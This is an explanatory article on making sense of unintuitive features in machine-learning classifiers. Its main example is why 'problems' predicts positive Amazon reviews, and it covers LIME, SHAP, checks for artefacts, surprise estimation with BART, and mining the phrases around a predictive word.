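# Explaining unintuitive features of machine-learning models: nearby words, training examples, prose and outside knowledge

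## Predictive features that make no sense to people

In machine learning, a feature is a measurable property of an input that a model uses to make a prediction, such as the presence of a word in a review or a patient's age. Some features predict well but make no sense to people. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to separate positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and found that the word "problems" was a sign of a positive review, because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" was a sign of a negative review, because buyers mention when a part does not fit but seldom praise one for fitting, which they expect. "Minutes" was a positive sign for car products, where reviewers wrote that something took five minutes to install, but a negative sign for pet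 products, where they wrote that something lasted only minutes.

Each link looks obvious once someone explains it. The usual tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model predictions understandable, don't provide that explanation. They produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction, or to a model's predictions in general. A reader can learn from an attribution that "problems" counts in a review's favour and still not know why.

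### A classifier that works on single words

Qu and colleagues trained one classifier for each of five product categories, each on 200,000 reviews, half with five stars and half with one. Every classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 further reviews from the same category, so the odd words come from models that classify reviews well. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items found, and a perfect score is 1.

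These classifiers treat a review as an unordered collection of single words. The software first discards stop words, which are very common words such as "the", and then turns each remaining word into a number called its TF-IDF weight, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In its basic form the weight of word $w$ in review $d$ is

$$x_{w,d} = \text{tf}(w,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

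where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the review, $N$ is the number of training reviews and $n_w$ is the number of those that contain the word. Rare words get more weight. With 200,000 training reviews, a word that occurs in 2,000 of them scores about 4.6 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in half of them scores about 0.7. Most software then rescales each review's weights so that long reviews do not get larger numbers merely for being long, which leaves every weight between 0 and 1.

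Logistic regression, the model that Qu and colleagues used, multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_w \beta_w\, x_{w,d}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the review is positive, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Training picks the constant $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_w$ that make the labels of the training reviews most probable, usually with a penalty on large coefficients.

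A coefficient is the change in log-odds when a word's weight rises by one unit and every other word stays the same. Suppose "problems" has a coefficient of 2 and a weight of 0.3 in some review. It adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. If the prediction would be 50% without the word, the word raises it to 65%. If it would be 90%, the word raises it only to 94%.

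The condition that every other word stays the same matters because words in reviews are often correlated. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points out that coefficients are not a reliable guide to each feature's contribution when features are correlated. A word can even appear mostly in negative reviews and have a positive coefficient, because other words in those reviews, such as "broke" and "refund", already account for the complaint.

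### What LIME and SHAP compute

Coefficients give a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across all inputs, but only sufficiently simple models have them. Two methods work on any classifier and give local explanations, which are attributions for a single prediction.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model around one input. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words to make thousands of altered copies, then runs the classifier on each copy and records the predicted probability. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, selects a few words, and fits a linear model to the probabilities based on whether those words are present. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Because LIME fits probabilities, these attributions are on a different scale from logistic-regression coefficients.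 In the example above, "problems" would get about 0.15 in the balanced review and about 0.04 in the one already at 90%. LIME could fit log-odds instead, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this would make the attributions less directly related to the predicted probability on which the decision is based.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and reveals one input's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in expected prediction when it is revealed. That change can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software fills in the unrevealed ones with values drawn from a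 background dataset, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes. This is one reason repeated runs can give different scores. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is $\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. If "problems" has an average weight of 0.01, its SHAP value in the example is $2 \times (0.3 - 0.01) = 0.58$ on the log-odds scale. In a review without the word, its SHAP value is $-0.02$.

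The two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong, because they rest on different assumptions (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024, *Why do explanations fail?*). SHAP has also drawn more fundamental criticism. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models for which SHAP scores are misleading, and notes that the tool is still growing in popularity.

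### Unintuitive features and artefacts

Qu and colleagues call a feature unintuitive when it is predictive both in the model and on test data but conflicts with human intuition. They exclude features that are predictive only because of an anomaly in the training data. This can happen when a word is so rare that a few chance occurrences determine its coefficient.

A feature that predicts well on test data can still fail on data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. Using LIME, they found that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out messages, because these came from the same collection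 and had the same pattern. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. After the researchers removed many of the suspect features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

"Posting" is an artefact, meaning that its link to the label comes from how the data were collected or sampled and fails elsewhere. An unintuitive feature also has a surprising link to the label, but it predicts the label reliably on new data. For this to be a useful test, the new data must come from a separate collection and concern the same task. "Minutes" reverses its meaning between car products and pet products, but it isn't an artefact in either because buyers in both groups really do write that way. The attribution alone doesn't distinguish artefacts from unintuitive features. "Posting" and "problems" both get large scores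 that baffle readers, but only the score for "posting" is a sign that the model is broken.

### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why "fit" predicts a negative review may be asking about the model, the data or the world. In the model, the word has a negative coefficient. In the data, car-product reviews that contain "fit" tend to describe parts that did not fit. The pattern arises in the world because buyers take a correct fit for granted and write about it only when a part doesn't fit.

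*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formalizes these distinctions by defining four ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is irrelevant to the fitted function if the function's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the label, or if it adds no information about the label once all other features are known. It is irrelevant to prediction if leaving it out does not raise the lowest achievable error, and causally irrelevant if setting it to another value would leave the outcome unchanged. "Fit" is relevant in the first three senses but not causally, since typing the word into a review does not change the buyer's satisfaction. So the world question is usually what process connects the two, rather than whether the feature causes the label.

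An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how far apart the answers can lie. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on random noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no connection with who they are. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. From these figures one can work out the exact log-odds of diabetes for a patient whose glucose and breakfast are both known:

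$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C - 43.7$$

In a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from a patient's glucose reading and the carbohydrates they ate at breakfast, carbohydrates have a negative coefficient. A patient with a glucose reading of 120 has about a 99% chance of having diabetes if they ate no breakfast, but only about a 0.5% chance if they ate 60 units of carbohydrate. The pattern is real, and a good model should use it. But anyone who reads the coefficient as a fact about health will conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

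The model question and the data question are both easy to answer here. The answer to the first is $-0.16$, and the answer to the second is that among patients with equal glucose, those who ate more are less likely to be ill. These answers remain puzzling until the reader knows that breakfast raises glucose, so a large breakfast explains a high reading that would otherwise point to disease. Martin and Haufe stress that this is knowledge of cause and effect, which in general nobody can recover from observations alone.

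People confuse these questions in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers. One is that a feature is "more important than" another "for the underlying phenomenon", which treats an answer to the question about the model as an answer to the question about the world. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. This is false even in the simple case above, where the SHAP value of "problems" was 0.58 but a one-unit rise would add 2 to the log-odds.

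Approaches to explaining an unintuitive feature differ in which question they can answer. A nearby-word explanation shows the words or phrases in which a predictive word typically occurs. It answers the data question when the pattern fits inside a phrase, but it may miss wider patterns. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes one such wider pattern, in which the city's name marks fake hotel reviews. A training-data explanation shows training examples that contain the feature, or statistics about them. It also addresses the data question and is not limited to neighbouring words. An attribution narrative is a prose version of attribution scores, now usually written by a language model. From the scores alone, it can answer only the model question. Answering the world question often requires outside knowledge, which is information found in neither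 the attributions nor the text around the feature. This is the case, for example, when a model assigns a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who have asthma.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The statement that "problems" raised the predicted probability of a positive review is faithful but, to most people, implausible. The statement "The model recognises the phrase 'no problems'" is plausible but false for the classifiers of Qu and colleagues, which work on single words. The standard English lists of stop words include "no", so the software removes it before the model receives the review. The phrase does belong in a correct answer to the data question.

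Researchers can directly test whether an explanation is faithful to a model when they know which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input, and found that LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. Bove and colleagues argue that a check of this kind should come before any other assessment, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users. Without it, nobody can tell whether a reader is confused because the explanation misdescribes the model or because the model itself is strange, so nobody knows which to fix.

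### How people read highlighted words

Readers misinterpret even faithful attributions. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with the most common display, which puts a darker colour behind words that mattered more to the model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, supposedly labelled by a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the colours at random because a real model's logic might not make sense either. They analysed the 7,500 ratings with a regression that allows curved relationships and accounts for each participant's rating habits.

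Colour strength dominated people's ratings, with an F statistic (a measure of the evidence for an effect) of about 729. Five other factors also had significant effects, with F values between 1.6 and 4.4, though none would have mattered if people had simply read the colours. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower in longer sentences. They also rose gradually during the session and depended on how a word's colour ranked among its neighbours.

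The fifth factor, a word's emotional charge, is the most relevant to unintuitive features. Participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than the colours warranted. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered an easier question, what would matter to them, instead of what mattered to the model. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Readers who do this will underrate features that are predictive but seem senseless.

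The distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, but some recur across studies. A German version with 25 participants, 3,750 ratings and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. A third study used attributions from a real sentiment model instead of random ones and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people over three kinds of display. Word length again affected the ratings, but replacing the colours with bar charts removed this effect. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the word-length and order effects in sentences from Wikipedia, with 64 participants for random colours and 36 for SHAP values. They also found that the colour of an adjacent word shifts a word's rating, so the shading of "New" affects how important "York" seems.

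The 2022 experiment by Schuff and colleagues measured perceived importance and, apart from an optional comment box, did not ask participants for reasons. It therefore does not show that people make up wrong reasons for puzzling words, although Qu and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. In the 300-person study by Qu and colleagues, participants given no explanation guessed the direction of unintuitive words no better than chance, which is more direct evidence that a bare word is not enough.

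## Choosing which features to explain and ruling out artefacts

A text classifier can have tens of thousands of features. Most need no explanation, either because they hardly affect its predictions or because their effect is easy to understand. Finding the rest involves listing the strongest features, checking that each one isn't an artefact, and then estimating which will surprise people. The check comes before the estimate because an artefact needs to be fixed, and explaining it would only hide the problem.

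### Listing the strongest features

For a linear model, you can use the coefficients to choose which features to explain. In the sentiment study, Qu and colleagues took the 200 words with the highest coefficients and the 200 with the lowest from each of their five classifiers. A list made this way can include words that have large coefficients but appear in few reviews. Ranking words by the average size of their SHAP values puts those that affect many predictions higher on the list, which is usually better for explaining a model's everyday behaviour.

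The sign of a coefficient can also be the opposite of the word's overall association with the label. Suppose a model has only two features, whether a review contains "replacement" ($A$) and whether it contains "broke" ($B$), and the reviews look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Words in the review | Share positive | Odds of positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| "Broke" only | 10% | 1 to 9 |
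| Both | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| "Replacement" only | 69% | 9 to 4 |

With or without "broke" in the review, "replacement" multiplies the odds by 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is about 0.81, so logistic regression fits these figures exactly:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.81\,A - 2.20\,B$$

Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 reviews containing "replacement" also contain "broke", because people mostly need a replacement when something breaks. Of those 900, 180 are positive, and of the other 100, about 69 are, which makes 249 positive reviews in 1,000, or about 25%. The model is still right to treat "replacement" as a positive sign. Among buyers whose product broke, those who mention a replacement are less often unhappy, perhaps because the seller sent them one. But anyone who looks up the reviews with "replacement" will find about three negative reviews for every positive one, and may conclude that the model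 should treat the word as a negative sign.

A model without "broke" would give "replacement" a negative coefficient, as long as more than 25% of the reviews without "replacement" are positive. Comparing each coefficient's sign with the share of positive examples among those that contain the feature therefore helps to find such cases. When the two disagree, the explanation has to name the other feature that changed the sign, which here is "broke". Qu and colleagues cite reports of unexpected regression coefficients from econometrics, psychology and education, some of them decades old, so the problem is much older than explainable AI.

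### Checking that a feature is real

The easiest check is whether a feature remains among the strongest when the training data change. Ten-fold cross-validation tests this by dividing the data into ten parts and training ten classifiers, each on a different nine of the parts. Qu and colleagues used it in their hotel-review study, which had only 1,600 reviews from Chicago. They kept a word only if it was among the 25 strongest for its class in all ten classifiers. Thirty words passed, 14 as signs of a fake review and 16 as signs of a genuine one.

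This removes words that rank highly only because of a few chance occurrences. But any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their reviews, so the check is weaker than ten repetitions would suggest. It can also discard real features. When two words carry similar information, as "luxury" and "luxurious" do, a small change in the data can shift weight from one to the other. Both words stayed on the list for the hotel reviews, but either could have dropped off.

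A Wald test compares a coefficient with its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error:

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta_w}{\text{SE}(\hat\beta_w)}$$

If a word had no effect, $z$ would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A coefficient of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 gives $z = 4$, which is unlikely to occur by chance. All the hotel words that Qu and colleagues selected had $z$-values outside this range.

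The 5% applies to a single test of one word, though. In a vocabulary of 5,000 words with no effect, about 250 would pass. Testing only the strongest words doesn't fix this, because selecting them favours words that look strong by chance. The usual formula also assumes that training put no penalty on large coefficients, but common software applies one by default. Without a penalty, a word that occurs in only one class has no finite coefficient. Its standard error becomes very large, so the most predictive word on the list can fail the test.

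The third check is to retrain the model without the word and measure how much worse it does. For the main part of the sentiment study, Qu and colleagues used only words whose omission caused a statistically significant drop in performance. This check misses words with close substitutes, since a model retrained without "luxury" can use "luxurious" instead. It can also miss a word with no substitute. In the invented example, a model retrained without "replacement" would still predict "negative" for reviews with "broke" and "positive" for the others, and would be right just as often. Only its probabilities would get worse, so the difference would appear in a measure that scores them, such as log loss, but not in accuracy.

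An artefact such as "posting" can pass all three checks, because it is present throughout the collection. Data from another source can expose it.

The fourth check also needs care. Qu and colleagues tested their Chicago classifier on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. "Chicago" is unlikely to help much there, since someone inventing a stay in Houston has little reason to mention it. But when the researchers trained a classifier on the three other cities, the names of those cities were among its strongest signs of a fake. The same pattern can appear in new data through different words, so it makes sense to look for a feature's counterpart there before calling the feature an artefact.

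The new data should also be collected by a different method. The hotel test is weaker than it looks because crowd workers wrote the fake reviews in both datasets. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the workers who wrote the positive Chicago fakes received a dollar per review and had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department. That assignment could have led them to write out the hotel's full name, including the city. If so, the same habit would show up in fake reviews for every city and pass the test, but it would be useless for detecting the fakes that spammers post.

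Mukherjee and colleagues compared these crowd-written reviews with reviews that Yelp's own filter had flagged as suspicious. To match the two sets, they used favourable reviews of popular Chicago hotels in both, half fake and half genuine. A classifier that used single words as features was right 87.8% of the time when trained and tested on the crowd-written set, and 67.6% of the time when trained and tested on the Yelp set. Guessing would give 50%.

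Some of that gap may be due to errors in Yelp's labels, since the filter is secret and nobody knows for certain which reviews are fake. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two kinds of fake really differ, because the filtered reviews use nearly the same words as the unfiltered ones, but mislabelled reviews would produce that similarity too. They also found that reviewers' behaviour predicted Yelp's decisions with 86% accuracy, so the labels are not random, though Yelp may simply be filtering by behaviour. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) warns that the difference between crowdsourced and real data is hard to ignore. For now, "Chicago" is a reliable sign of a fake written by a crowd worker, and its value against commercial fakes is unknown.

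### Testing whether the model uses the feature

A neural network has no coefficients that show whether it uses a feature, and attributions are an unreliable substitute. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training data to produce models that verifiably relied on them, then tested attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also highlight an artefact that the model did not use.

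A more direct test is to edit the feature out of an input and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this. Its main test case was natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the crowdsourced dataset used, a negation in the second sentence is a common sign of a contradiction, though many contradictions need no negation.

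A language model first reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were linked to a label in one part of the sample and again in a separate part. They also corrected for the number of tests, which addresses the problem of the 250 lucky words. They then chose ten of the remaining patterns.

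A language model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between the two sentences, and another model checked the result. In a hand check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

BERT, an older neural language model, used nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Word overlap had the largest effect. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points. Three patterns that made BERT more likely to predict a contradiction had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

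The pattern with the strongest link to a label in the data failed the test on both models. In this pattern, the first sentence has a word like "always" or "every" and the second has a word like "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it (odds ratio 10.01). Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not influence the model. But the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach significance. The average drop they report for it is 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed.

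Their results on film reviews need a similar caution. In each of two datasets, ten patterns made of sentiment words passed the statistical tests, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty were common enough to test by editing, and BERT appeared to use none of them. Its probabilities moved by less than one point on average. This is probably because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other negative wording replaced the deleted word and BERT responded to that. That seems more likely than BERT ignoring words like "stupid" and "worst". Replacing "no more problems" with "no more trouble" might likewise change little even if "problems" is important.

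A model can also depend on a feature that is not an artefact. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the confirmed pattern with the largest effect was derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them cut the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. Insults are good evidence of toxicity, so a moderator would want a classifier to use them. UNMASK finds surface patterns that a model depends on, but someone still has to judge whether each is a legitimate reason for the prediction, and data from another source remain the best evidence for that. The method is also limited to patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and style. When several patterns occur together, the edits remove them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each.

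### Fixing or disabling an artefact

A plausible explanation of an artefact makes it look legitimate. Someone asked to explain "posting" could suggest that atheists spend more time in online discussions. A reader who accepted this would keep trusting a classifier that performs little better than chance on web pages.

Where the artefact is a known string of text, such as a message header, developers can delete it from the data and retrain. Ravuru and Srivastava addressed patterns that are harder to delete, such as word overlap. Their most effective remedy for BERT used a small second model trained only on the suspect patterns. The two models' predictions are combined during training, so the main model gains little from learning patterns the small one has already learned. They also reweighted the examples so that no pattern occurred mostly with one label. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs for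 which relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4%, barely above chance, to 65.0%. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points.

Another option is to disable part of a trained model. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small neural networks that compress each text into 30 learned features. They displayed each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and asked ten crowd workers which class the cloud suggested. If most workers did not choose the class the feature supported in the model, the researchers set the feature's outgoing weights to zero and retrained the last layer.

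They tried this on newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, the same task that exposed "posting". Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. Based on the crowd's answers, they disabled about 14 of the 30 features on average. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects, as one would expect from removing an artefact.

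The weakness of this approach is that it relies on intuition to decide what to remove. Crowd workers who saw "problems" or "fit" would probably vote to disable them as well. In an experiment with clothing reviews, crowd workers rejected a feature that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews because parents wrote that a child loved the item. With this and similar features disabled, the model did better on reviews of music and restaurants, where such phrases are of little use. But the phrase may be a good feature for a model that will only read clothing reviews. A surprising feature should therefore be tested on other data before anyone disables it.

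Intuition can lead people to keep biased features too. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also trained networks to detect abusive language, using data that led the networks to treat mentions of women as a sign of abuse. Disabling the features that the crowd rejected made this gender bias worse. The crowd had kept features that mixed gender with real abuse, as in "these girls are terrible", because they did suggest the right class. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, about 18 of the 30, the bias on the original dataset fell, but so did F1, by 4%.

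Larger networks have too many learned features for people to inspect one by one, so recent work looks for the parts that process an artefact. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the wrong actor's name into a test review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. An artefact this rare would hardly affect overall accuracy, which is another reason why the removal check is not enough.

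The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. Switching off these heads reduced the damage from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. They caution that other heads can sometimes take over the work of disabled ones. The researchers also knew in advance what the artefact was, whereas developers of real systems usually don't.

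### Estimating which features will surprise people

The features that pass the checks are real, but many are obvious and need no explanation, such as "great" predicting a positive review. Asking people about every word is expensive, so Qu and colleagues used a language model called BART as a stand-in for an average shopper. BART can estimate the probability that one text follows from another, so it can be used as a zero-shot classifier, one that assigns labels without training on the task.

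For each word $w$ and sentiment $y$, they gave it the statement "In Amazon reviews of [CATEGORY] products, word w is y", with the category filled in. The result is a probability that the word conveys positive sentiment, and the probability for negative sentiment is one minus that. Comparing this number with the direction in the trained classifier shows which words need explaining:

| BART's probability of "positive" | Word predicts positive reviews | Word predicts negative reviews |
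|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Explain: contradicts intuition | Leave: expected |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Explain: no clear intuition | Explain: no clear intuition |
| Above 0.8 | Leave: expected | Explain: contradicts intuition |

"Problems" is in the top left cell and "fit" in the bottom right.

To validate the scores, Qu and colleagues drew 120 words from each of the five product categories and had five people judge each word as positive, negative or "not sure". They turned the answers into a human score:

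$$P_{\text{people}} = \frac{n_{\text{positive}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{not sure}}}{5}$$

Three votes for positive, one for negative and one "not sure" give a score of 0.7. Across the 600 words, the correlation between the human scores and BART's was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

This is strong evidence that BART can tell words that seem positive from words that seem negative, but weaker evidence about words in the middle of the scale. The researchers deliberately chose words from across the whole range, and a few hundred clear cases can produce a high correlation even if the two scores often disagree about the rest. The human score also doesn't distinguish words about which people have no intuition from words about which their intuitions conflict. It is 0.5 both when all five people are unsure and when two say positive, two say negative and one is unsure.

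The validation does not show that 0.2 and 0.8 are the right cut-offs either. Participants who later judged words selected with these cut-offs, without any explanation, got the direction right half the time. This confirms that the words were not obvious, but participants would have scored well below half if most of the words had contradicted their intuition. Overall, the words seem to have left people uncertain more than misled them.

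This matters for tasks where people have little intuition. Most shoppers have a sense of whether "terrible" belongs in a positive review, but few could say whether "bathroom" belongs in a genuine one. If BART reproduced their uncertainty, nearly every word would score between 0.2 and 0.8, and the method would select all of those words. Confident scores would reflect something other than what people think. Qu and colleagues validated the method only on sentiment, and they name deception, toxicity and sarcasm as tasks where the links between words and labels are more complicated.

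People who have no intuition about a feature may not be surprised by it. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) sets out to test the hypothesis that people who cannot judge whether a model is correct are more likely to agree with it. If the hypothesis is right, some readers will accept "Chicago" as a sign of a fake without wondering why, and a method that looks for surprise will miss a word they don't understand. The relevant intuition also depends on the audience. For example, language models can look for surprising effects in clinical models, where the expectations that matter are a doctor's.

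Before using such scores on a new task, it is worth repeating the validation on a small scale, with perhaps 50 words and five judges from the intended audience. If most answers are "not sure", the scores cannot show which words to explain first. When the list is short, the alternative is to explain every feature that passes the checks. In the hotel study, Qu and colleagues looked for an explanation of all 30 words without ranking them by surprise.

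## Explaining a feature by the words around it

A word that looks wrong by itself can make sense in its phrase, so nearby-word explanations show the words around it. Readers grasp these phrases quickly, but the selection rule heavily affects which phrases they see, and the phrases may describe something that is not available to the model.

### Mining typical phrases

Qu and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this task, which they call contextual pattern mining. The algorithm takes a word and a label, such as "problems" and "positive", and goes through the training reviews that contain the word and have that label.

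In each review, the algorithm starts at the word and tries increasingly long phrases around it, up to five words on each side. BART, the zero-shot classifier that also predicted which words would surprise people, estimates the probability that each phrase conveys the label. The shortest phrase that scores above 0.8 becomes a candidate. If no phrase does, the review contributes no candidate. In "I have had no more problems since I fitted it", "more problems" would presumably score too low and "no more problems" would score above 0.8, so "no more problems" would become the candidate.

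A common word can produce hundreds of candidates, many of them nearly identical. Qu and colleagues thin them out with a procedure based on maximal marginal relevance, a technique that search engines use to avoid showing near-duplicates. The most frequent phrase goes first. Each later choice has to be frequent but also different in meaning from the phrases already chosen. To measure this, a neural network turns each phrase into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as their similarity. If $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims, one can write the score of a candidate $p$ as

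$$\text{score}(p) = \lambda\,\text{freq}(p) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\cos(p, s)$$

Suppose "no more problems" occurs in 200 reviews, "no problems" in 160 and "without any problems" in 100. The second and third phrases then have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.5 relative to the first. If their similarities to the first are 0.9 and 0.5, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ "no problems" scores −0.05 and "without any problems" scores 0. The rarer phrase is ranked second because it differs more from the first.

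The algorithm runs once for each label, so every word gets phrases for both directions. These are some of the phrases it found:

| Word | Direction in the model | Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| problems | positive | without any problems | problems with |
| minutes | positive | installs in minutes | broke within minutes |
| star | negative | 5 star | one star |
| money | negative | worth the money | waste of money |

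Both phrases for "money" sound natural, but they don't show which kind is more common, so a reader could use them to justify either direction. The phrases need counts beside them, and participants in the user study did best when they had phrases and counts together.

### How context reverses a word

Some invented counts show how the phrases and the numbers fit together. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "problems", in a training set that is half positive and half negative:

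| Context of "problems" | Positive | Negative | Share positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "no" or "without" | 540 | 60 | 90% | +2.20 |
| Anywhere else | 80 | 320 | 20% | −1.39 |
| All reviews with the word | 620 | 380 | 62% | +0.49 |

The first log-odds, for example, is $\ln(540/60) = 2.20$. "Problems" is a very good sign after "no" or "without" but, as intuition suggests, a bad sign where nothing negates it. Overall, the word is a positive sign because 60% of the reviews negate it. If the shares of 90% and 20% stayed the same, it would be a positive sign whenever more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the reviews negated it.

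The explanation has two parts. First, negation reverses the word's meaning, which every reader knows. Second, reviewers who mention problems mostly do so to report that they had none, which people fail to think of when they see the word alone.

The same table can be used to check any mined phrase, by removing the reviews that match it and seeing whether the word still predicts the label in the rest. Here only 20% of the remaining reviews are positive, so the negated phrases explain the whole puzzle. If the remaining reviews had also been 62% positive, the phrases would have explained nothing, even if they looked natural.

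### Phrases that already sound like the label

That check matters because the 0.8 threshold selects for plausibility. A phrase qualifies if it occurs in positive reviews and BART classifies it as positive. The algorithm doesn't compare how often the phrase occurs in negative reviews, where someone might write "I was hoping for no more problems". It will also find phrases for a word that has no real link to the label, as long as some of the word's contexts seem to fit the label.

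The filter can also miss the true reason. One participant in the study by Qu and colleagues explained "heavy" as a sign of sturdiness. That may well be why some buyers use the word approvingly, but a phrase like "it is quite heavy" sounds neutral out of context and might never reach 0.8.

The opposite problem arises when a word already sounds like the label. Readers learn nothing new from the negative phrases "problems with" and "problems since", which probably appear because "problems" is so negative by itself that one more word is enough to pass the threshold.

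Counting how often each phrase appears under both labels easily fixes much of this. In the invented example, "no" or "without" comes before "problems" in 60% of the reviews that contain "problems", and 90% of those 60% are positive. A phrase that appears in only 2% of the reviews containing the word, or that is positive only half the time, is a poor explanation even if BART's confidence in it is high.

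### What a single-word model can see

The counts describe the reviews, but the single-word classifiers of Qu and colleagues never receive the stop word "no". It is less clear whether they receive "without". The researchers cite two software packages for this kind of preprocessing, scikit-learn and NLTK, and "without" is on scikit-learn's stop-word list but not NLTK's. Under NLTK's list, "without" would remain as a separate feature with its own coefficient, but the model still could not tell whether it came before "problems" or elsewhere in the review.

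Such a model gets the same evidence from the word "problems" in "no problems" and "nothing but problems". Using only this word, it would classify all 1,000 reviews as positive and be correct on 620 of them. A model that could detect the negation would classify 860 correctly. The negated phrase explains why training gave the word a positive coefficient and indicates where the model is likely to go wrong. In the 320 negative reviews with an unnegated "problems", the word pushes the prediction toward positive, and other words have to correct it.

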